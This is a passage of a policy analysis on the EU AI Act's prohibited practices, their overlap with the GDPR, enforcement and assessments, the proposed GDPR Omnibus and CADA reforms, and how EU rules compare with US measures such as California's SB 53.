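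The definition of biometric data is also disputed. The ban covers only emotions inferred from biometric data, such as a face or voice, and not from written text. Under the GDPR, data are biometric only if they allow or confirm someone's unique identification. The AI Act's definition leaves out that condition, and the Commission applies the Act's definition to the ban. FPF objects that the Act's preamble calls for reading the term "in the light of" the GDPR. The choice of definition could decide a case like Budapest Bank's, because the Hungarian authority treated the voice data as ordinary personal data. The Commission's interpretation fits the purpose of the ban better, because under the GDPR definition a bank might escape the ban by using software that could read employees' emotions but not identify them.

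FPF also asks whether the ban covers inferring intentions, for example when software predicts from an employee's face that they are about to resign. The Act's definition of an emotion recognition system mentions intentions, but the ban does not. The Dutch DPA reads the ban as covering both emotions and intentions.

### The new ban on sexual deepfakes

The AI Omnibus, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), added two prohibitions to Article 5. One concerns AI that generates or manipulates realistic intimate or sexually explicit material of an identifiable person without their explicit consent, and the other concerns child sexual abuse material. The Commission counts them together as a ninth prohibited practice. Both took effect on 2 December 2026 (Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026).

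A provider breaks the new rules if its system is intended to produce such material. A provider also breaks them if its system can foreseeably and repeatedly produce the material without significant technical modification, and the provider has not taken reasonable and adequate measures to prevent this. A deployer breaks them only by using a system to make such material. An app that undresses people in photographs is therefore illegal in itself, while an ordinary image generator is legal if it has adequate safeguards. For these two bans, legislators have put into law a version of the duty that the Commission had inferred for general-purpose systems.

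### Can the GDPR allow what the AI Act bans?

FPF asks which law prevails when a practice banned by the AI Act involves a solely automated decision that meets one of the exceptions in Article 22 of the GDPR, such as explicit consent. It argues that the AI Act cannot simply override the GDPR by being the more specific law, because Article 2(7) says the Act "shall not affect" the GDPR. FPF also finds the Commission's assurance that the two laws apply "alongside" each other weaker than the Act's wording.

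The two laws do not conflict in this example, because the organisation can obey both by not engaging in the practice. An exception under Article 22 of the GDPR lifts that article's restriction, but it does not give anyone a right to make the decision. The laws would conflict only if the GDPR required something that the AI Act forbids, and FPF gives no example of that.

Article 2(7) supports this reading. The AI Omnibus restated the clause in July 2026 and made it subject to Articles 4a and 59. Article 4a allows organisations to process sensitive data under strict conditions to detect and correct bias, and Article 59 allows the reuse of personal data in supervised test environments. If these permissions had to be named as exceptions, the clause is presumably there to stop the AI Act from weakening data protection in other ways, which a ban does not do.

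The AI Act's treatment of consent also suggests that consent under the GDPR does not by itself lift a ban. The legislators wrote an exception for explicit consent into the new ban on intimate images, but not into the ban on reading employees' emotions. The exception would be unnecessary if consent under the GDPR were already enough.

FPF supports its concern by noting that data protection authorities have allowed some facial recognition and have found fixable faults in emotion recognition systems. Denmark's decision to allow facial recognition at Brøndby's stadium, which FPF covered in 2022, does not conflict with the AI Act, which bans live facial recognition only for law enforcement. The Budapest Bank case is poor evidence that the GDPR permits emotion recognition at work, since the authority told the bank to stop.

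Money laundering law comes closer to conflicting with the AI Act. It requires banks to screen and profile their customers, and FPF notes that the Act's ban on crime prediction may apply when they do. A bank can probably still comply with both laws by basing its assessments on suspicious transactions as well as profiles.

The EDPB has answered a similar question about the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, which forbids advertising based on profiling with sensitive data. According to its *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026), the ban applies even if the platform has a valid legal ground and a valid exception under the GDPR. The guidelines do not cover the AI Act, but the same reasoning would resolve FPF's example.

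FPF suggested that the EDPB issue guidelines on the AI Act as well, and the EDPB and the Commission are preparing some jointly. In November 2025 the European Data Protection Supervisor expected them by early 2026, according to Andrews's *Joint guidelines on GDPR-AI Act interplay to come soon, EDPS says*. In June 2026, Roccia wrote in *A view from Brussels* that a draft could come soon and a final version by the end of the year. Neither body appears to have published a draft by early December. The topics an EDPB official described to Roccia's audience were transparency, risk assessments, bias detection and accountability, so the guidelines may not address Article 2(7) directly.

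### Who enforces the bans?

A company that breaches Article 5 can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two.

National authorities enforce most of these rules, and FPF worries that they will apply the rules differently. France's data protection authority, CNIL, handles five of the original bans, including those on crime prediction and emotion recognition. The French audiovisual regulator and consumer protection authority share the bans on manipulation and on exploiting vulnerabilities. Ireland's bill of February 2026 proposed a central AI office to coordinate several regulators. The central bank would cover financial services, the Workplace Relations Commission would cover employment, and the media regulator and the Data Protection Commission would cover certain other parts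 of the rules.

If an Irish bank analysed its employees' emotions during calls, the Workplace Relations Commission would deal with the AI Act and the Data Protection Commission with the GDPR. The central bank might also claim a role. In France, CNIL could handle both laws. Dividing the work makes sense where a regulator knows its sector, but two authorities could assess the same recordings and reach different conclusions. AZOP's *DMA and GDPR* notes that in July 2026 the EDPB called for a clear legal basis for sharing information between regulators.

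The AI Omnibus has since given the Commission's AI Office exclusive power over AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, and over AI that is part of a very large online platform or search engine, with exceptions for law enforcement and some financial institutions, for example. A national authority that suspects a breach by one of these providers can ask the AI Office to act, and the office must say within four months whether it will. A case about a chatbot made by a major developer would normally go to the AI Office, while one about an employer's emotion recognition software would usually stay with national authorities. FPF's concern remains valid for cases that stay with national authorities.

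In February 2026, FPF reported that no authority had announced any action over a prohibited practice. That still appears to be true in early December. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) covered what it called the first test of the Act's enforcement, involving OpenAI and Anthropic. In November, Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission was questioning both companies about safety incidents. Neither report presents this as a prohibited-practice case under Article 5.

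DPAs, by contrast, have already punished some of the same conduct under the GDPR. In September 2024 the Dutch authority fined Clearview AI more than €30 million over its facial recognition database. Clearview argued that it served the interests of law enforcement, but the authority said a private company cannot rely on fighting crime as a legitimate interest.

### Two kinds of assessment

High-risk systems must pass a conformity assessment, which checks whether they meet the AI Act's requirements. The GDPR has its own check, the data protection impact assessment. The two assessments differ because the AI Act is a product safety law and the GDPR directly protects fundamental rights, as Fazlioglu explains in *EU AI Act* (2026).

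| | Conformity assessment | Data protection impact assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Who does it | The provider, in some cases with an independent body | The controller |
| When | Before the system goes on the market or into service, and again after a substantial modification | Before any processing that is likely to pose a high risk to people |
| What it examines | The system's risk management, data quality, documentation, human oversight, accuracy and security, and the provider's quality management | Whether the processing is necessary and proportionate, what risks it poses to people, and how to reduce them |

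If a software company sells a credit-scoring system to a bank, the company carries out the conformity assessment, and the bank assesses how the system will use its customers' data. A credit agency that builds and runs its own system would have to do both. A system that passes the conformity assessment can still fail the bank's assessment, because even an accurate and well-documented system can use data that the bank has no legal ground to process.

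Some deployers, including public bodies and lenders that use AI credit scoring, must also assess the system's effects on fundamental rights. The AI Omnibus lets them reuse relevant parts of their data protection assessment. An EDPB official told Roccia's audience that anyone who has to do the fundamental rights assessment most likely has to do the data protection one too, but not necessarily the other way round.

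FPF has published a step-by-step guide to conformity assessments, written with OneTrust, and still listed it among its AI Act resources in April 2026. OneTrust sells compliance software and benefits when organisations take these assessments seriously, so readers should check whether each step is a legal duty or just good practice. The latest edition, from April 2025, predates the AI Omnibus, which changed the assessment procedure for AI in regulated products and postponed the high-risk rules.

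The main deadlines are now:

- **2 December 2026:** the ban on sexual deepfakes and child sexual abuse material took effect. Providers of generative AI that was already on the market before August 2026 also had to start marking its output in a machine-readable form.
- **2 December 2027:** the requirements begin for high-risk uses such as credit scoring, recruitment and permitted emotion recognition.
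- **2 August 2028:** they begin for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices.
- **2 August 2030:** providers and deployers of older high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply.

Other high-risk systems already in use when the rules begin are exempt until their design changes significantly. A lender that starts using a credit-scoring system in November 2027 could keep using it for years without meeting the new requirements, although Article 5 and the GDPR would still apply.

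## How would the EU's reforms change its rules on AI, and how do they compare with the US approach?

The European Commission wants to loosen the GDPR's rules on AI. In November 2025 it proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. The part that would amend the GDPR, which FPF calls the GDPR Omnibus, is still a proposal, whereas the AI Omnibus has already changed the AI Act.

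It was also a reversal for the Commission, whose 2024 evaluation of the GDPR had recommended more guidance and better implementation. In January 2025 two Commission representatives told a Brussels conference that the Commission did not intend to reopen the law, as Zanfir-Fortuna recalled a year later in an article for the Future of Privacy Forum. Much of the pressure for change came from Mario Draghi, the former president of the European Central Bank. His September 2024 report on European competitiveness criticised member states for applying the GDPR inconsistently, and a year later he called for "radical simplification".

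Christopher Kuner of Maastricht University replied to Draghi in *The Draghi Dilemma*, a guest post on FPF's blog. FPF notes that the post reflects only Kuner's opinion, although he is one of its senior fellows. Kuner accepts the complaint about inconsistency but objects that Draghi treated the GDPR as red tape and never mentioned that it protects fundamental rights. Because it protects those rights, he argues, changing its principles could lead to a challenge before the CJEU. He wants any reform to be based on evidence, address a few specific problems and leave the level of protection intact.

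Kuner also dismisses the one study Draghi cited, which found that the GDPR creates economic inefficiencies, on the grounds that efficiency is not one of the law's main goals. This goes too far, since he himself lists efficiency among the criteria for assessing the GDPR, and a law can protect a fundamental right and still cost small companies more than necessary. His concern about procedure was better founded. The Commission's call for evidence on the coming package did not mention the GDPR, and he suspected that amendments to the law might arrive without public consultation. Zanfir-Fortuna later wrote that the reopening of the GDPR came "without much debate or public consultation, if any".

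### When coded records stop being personal data

Organisations often replace names with codes and keep the key separately, which lawyers call pseudonymisation. In September 2025 the CJEU confirmed in the SRB case that coded data can be personal for one holder and not for another, depending on whether each has the means to identify people. The Commission proposed adding a similar rule to the GDPR's definition of personal data. Under its wording, data would not be personal for a company that has no means reasonably likely to be used to identify people, even if a later recipient could identify them.

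Suppose a hospital gives coded patient records to an analytics company and keeps the key. The company cannot tell who the patients are. It sells the records to an insurer, which works out the names by matching treatment dates with its own claims. On Zanfir-Fortuna's reading of the proposal, the company never processed personal data, so the GDPR would not govern the sale. The company would need no legal ground to sell the records, or to publish them. The hospital would still need a legal ground for handing them over, and the insurer would need one for using them.

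She objects that this would narrow the scope of the whole law and leave DPAs little room to apply the court's test case by case. A DPA might want to consider that the company was selling to a buyer able to identify the patients, but the new wording would make that irrelevant. She also expects effects abroad, because countries including Brazil, China and India have borrowed much of the GDPR's broad definition.

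The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor also opposed the change in a joint opinion. They adopted it on 10 February 2026, according to Cuatrecasas' *EDPB and EDPS publish Joint Opinion on the Digital Omnibus Proposal* (2026). White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that the Supervisor, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, said the change "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data".

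Even some supporters of reform agree on this point. CERRE's *Making Data Protection Fit for the Age of AI* (2026) calls the package "constructive" overall but argues that lawmakers should not promote innovation by amending the GDPR's basic concepts. CERRE is a research centre whose members include companies. Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and Mozilla gave support or input to the paper, though CERRE says they are not responsible for its contents.

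The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, has dropped the new definition. Its negotiating position of 21 October 2026 keeps the existing one and adds rules on pseudonymisation. The EDPB would give technical and legal advice on applying those rules consistently, according to *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026).

### A legal ground for developing and operating AI

The Commission also proposed a new Article 88c, which would let companies rely on legitimate interests when they use personal data to develop or run AI, except where a member state's law requires consent. Many developers already use this ground. Under the EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), a consultation draft, developers can rely on it for scraping if they meet the usual conditions, including weighing their interests against those of the people whose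 data they collect. The EDPB suggests precautions such as skipping websites that clearly object to scraping and filtering out certain kinds of data.

The EDPB and the Supervisor therefore saw no need for the new article. If lawmakers keep it, the two bodies want them to clarify the balancing exercise and the right to object, and to require more transparency, according to *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus*, a slide presentation from the privacy professionals' association IAPP.

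CERRE disagrees and considers the article an improvement, because uncertainty about the legal ground has held back European AI developers. The International Center for Law & Economics, which also supports the change, adds that the EDPB accepts legitimate interests only in terms that leave DPAs as much discretion as possible. That description is fair, since DPAs apply the test case by case. But CERRE finds that the Commission's draft uses the vague phrase "where appropriate", does not define the "operation" of AI, omits the interests of third parties and lets member states bring back a consent requirement. With those flaws, the article might only move the uncertainty elsewhere.

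Zanfir-Fortuna also argues that the proposal would end technology-neutral data protection law, which applies the same rules whatever tools an organisation uses. AI appears throughout the amendments, even in the new definition of scientific research. Latvia similarly warned, in comments that the Council of the EU (2026) compiled in March, that an exception for a single technology could fragment the law.

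A retailer that predicts which customers will leave can already rely on legitimate interests, whether it uses AI or a simple spreadsheet formula. If Article 88c only confirms this for AI, the retailer gains little by choosing AI. But if the article makes the balancing test easier to pass for AI, the retailer would have a legal reason to prefer it even where the effect on customers is the same.

The difference is clearer for sensitive data. The GDPR forbids processing such data unless an exception applies, and the Commission proposed a new exception for AI development and operation, which would not cover someone using a spreadsheet. It is meant for sensitive data that remain in a dataset incidentally, for example when a developer scrapes a forum and picks up a post about someone's depression. The developer would have to try to avoid collecting such data, remove what it finds, and protect what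 it cannot reasonably remove. CERRE wants this approach to apply throughout a system's life. The EDPB and the Supervisor asked for clarity on the exception's scope.

Article 88c would let people object to the use of their data, but ztfr.eu's *The Digital Omnibus and AI* points out that this right becomes "largely theoretical" after training, for the same reason that erasure is difficult. The right would be more useful if developers had to tell people before training began and give them time to respond.

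### The Council changes its mind

In April 2026 a Council draft rejected Article 88c, and Agence Europe reported in a headline that the Council had "definitively" ruled it out. The Council's October position, however, includes a revised version, Article 88bis, and allows the use of sensitive data in AI training subject to new safeguards.

The privacy campaign group noyb, led by Max Schrems, calls this "digital expropriation". In *AI* (2026), noyb argues that the Council's text would make almost any processing lawful if it took place in the context of AI, including the use of old chats and social media posts. Rudl gives a less drastic account, reporting that Article 6 of the GDPR would remain the legal basis and that the right to object would also remain. The usual balancing test would then still apply, so noyb is right about the effect only if Article 88bis settles the test's outcome in advance.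 Noyb does have a good point about the safeguards, because the Council refers to the right to object and to controllers' general duty to comply with the GDPR, both of which would apply anyway.

CERRE finds that the GDPR's compliance costs are largely fixed and weigh most heavily on small companies. But it also finds that several of the Omnibus's measures could strengthen large incumbents, which can afford repeated legal assessments and already hold vast amounts of data. Schrems of noyb likewise expects the big American companies to gain most.

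### Automated decisions and access to data

The Commission would turn Article 22's prohibition into a list of cases where organisations may make the automated decisions it covers. A more practical change would let a company rely on the contract exception even if a human could have made the same decision. At present, a rejected loan applicant can argue that the bank did not need to automate its refusal because an employee could have read the application. The amendment would remove that argument, though the applicant could still ask for a human to review the result.

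This change met early resistance. The Council's first compromise text appeared to leave out the changes to Article 22, which EDRi, a network of European digital rights groups, welcomed in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). In June, a joint draft report from the European Parliament's civil liberties and industry committees largely preserved safeguards on automated decisions, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026).

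The Commission also proposed to restrict people's right of access to their data. CERRE considers criticism of this proposal partly overstated, but recommends protecting people's ability to use access requests to contest decisions, as the Uber and Ola drivers did. A worker or borrower who cannot learn why a system rejected them will struggle to use any right under Article 22.

### Where the GDPR Omnibus stands

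Rudl reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position. Germany objected partly because the Commission had not carried out an impact assessment first. Parliament expects to agree its own position in February 2027. The two institutions will then negotiate a final text, with the Commission taking part, so the October wording could still change considerably.

Zanfir-Fortuna's objection to the definition has largely prevailed in the Council, but the rules written specially for AI have survived. Some people still oppose these rules. In a survey of 114 senior compliance professionals in Irish financial services, 64% opposed letting organisations use personal data for AI without first obtaining consent (Kitson, 2026, *Compliance experts warn EU AI proposal could weaken data privacy*). But the GDPR already allows this in some cases, so the result reflects opinion of the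 current law as much as of the reform.

### CADA and the "AI first" principle

In June 2026 the Commission proposed the Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA). Part of it concerns the cloud services that public bodies buy, and aims to make the EU less dependent on foreign technology. Zanfir-Fortuna's analysis for the Future of Privacy Forum, *CADA*, focuses on the parts that promote AI, which she thinks have received too little attention.

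Those parts place duties mainly on governments. Each member state would have to:

- adopt a national cloud and AI strategy within a year of the law's entry into force
- set up Centers for AI to help businesses and public bodies adopt the technology
- designate at least one zone with faster permits for data centres within six months.

The Commission and member states would also have to provide enough computing power, within available capacity, for selected frontier AI projects involving at least three member states. Companies have virtually no obligations under these parts, but they do face conditions under the part on public procurement. For example, a cloud provider seeking one of the higher assurance levels could not use data generated through its service to train AI systems operated by non-EU companies.

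CADA would also write the "AI first" principle into EU law without defining it. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen introduced the idea in an October 2025 speech, saying that anyone facing a new challenge should first ask "how can AI help?" CADA's preamble refers to the principle "as defined" in the Commission's Apply AI Strategy, but Zanfir-Fortuna found that the strategy uses the term AI first "policy" and does not clearly define that either.

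A town council with a backlog of planning applications could take "AI first" to mean that it should consider using AI, that it should use AI unless it has a reason not to, or that it must justify hiring more staff instead. The preamble supports the mildest reading, because it refers to urging organisations to reflect on AI's benefits and risks. The articles mention the principle only in the objectives of the Centers for AI and the contents of national strategies, so the council would probably have no direct duty to follow it. But a member state could adopt a stricter version in its strategy, and a clear definition would prevent disputes about whether EU law required that version.

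Zanfir-Fortuna sees a further change in how CADA treats data for AI training. CADA would require national strategies to include measures to make high-quality data accessible and prevent "data bottlenecks". Other provisions promote the reuse of health data and the sharing of training data between public services. She reads "data" without a qualifier as covering both personal and non-personal data, because CADA specifies which it means when it means only one.

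She thinks these measures build on the GDPR Omnibus. If that proposal fails, member states could come under pressure to open up data that the GDPR still restricts. A developer might see a hospital's refusal to share patient records as a bottleneck, while a DPA might see it as compliance. CADA mentions techniques that could ease the conflict, such as federated learning, which trains a shared model while each hospital keeps its own records.

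### How different is the American approach?

Zanfir-Fortuna compares CADA with the White House's AI Action Plan and Japan's AI Promotion Act, both from 2025. CADA and the American plan aim to speed up permits for data centres, make government a leading user of AI, give start-ups and researchers access to computing power, and open up data for training. Both require action mainly from public authorities and little from AI companies.

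Zanfir-Fortuna acknowledges that CADA would bind member states, whereas the Action Plan is executive policy. She puts more stress on another difference, that the EU would be promoting AI with a safety law, the AI Act, already in place. She suggests that this could make CADA easier to accept and implement in Europe. That is plausible, but the Act's high-risk rules may reassure people less now that the AI Omnibus has postponed them. She herself writes that CADA and the AI Omnibus both seem to relax the EU's regulation of AI.

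The contrast also looks smaller when state laws are included. In September 2025 California adopted SB 53, the first US state law specifically on the safety and transparency of the most advanced AI models. According to FPF's explainer on SB 53, the law covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a yearly account of how they manage catastrophic risks. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

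California has also adopted privacy regulations on automated decisions, which took effect in January 2026. A business that uses automated technology to make significant decisions about consumers must notify them beforehand, let them opt out and give them information about its use on request. These rights resemble the GDPR's, but the GDPR's Article 22 prohibits a qualifying decision unless an exception applies, while California allows it until the consumer opts out. Someone who ignores the notice therefore has less protection in California than in the EU.

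The United States also has binding AI rules, and California, like the EU, promotes AI as well as regulating it. But the US rules are much narrower than the EU's. SB 53 covers catastrophic risks from a small number of developers. It has no equivalent of the AI Act's bans on social scoring or reading employees' emotions, and its maximum penalty is far smaller than the AI Act's fines. At federal level, the White House's AI accord of September 2026 is voluntary, so it does not create the legal duties that Zanfir-Fortuna finds missing from the Action Plan.

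A George Washington University conference found that the EU and US diverge less on AI than people often say. That is true of their policies for promoting AI and, to some extent, of their rules for frontier developers. It is less true of everyday uses such as hiring and lending, where Americans' rights can depend on the state they live in. Zanfir-Fortuna has called for a US federal privacy law, which could reduce those differences between states.

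In the *FPF Statement on the adoption of the EU AI Act*, Jules Polonetsky of the Future of Privacy Forum (FPF) called the Act "a comprehensive, binding law, with broad extraterritorial effect" and expected it to play a crucial role in the global debate. He welcomed its definition of AI systems because it is compatible with the one proposed by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries that includes the United States. He also warned of a "long and complicated road ahead" in putting the Act into practice. The statement does not compare the EU and US approaches, or mention US state laws or a federal privacy law. It is his only statement in FPF's list of AI Act resources, last updated in April 2026.
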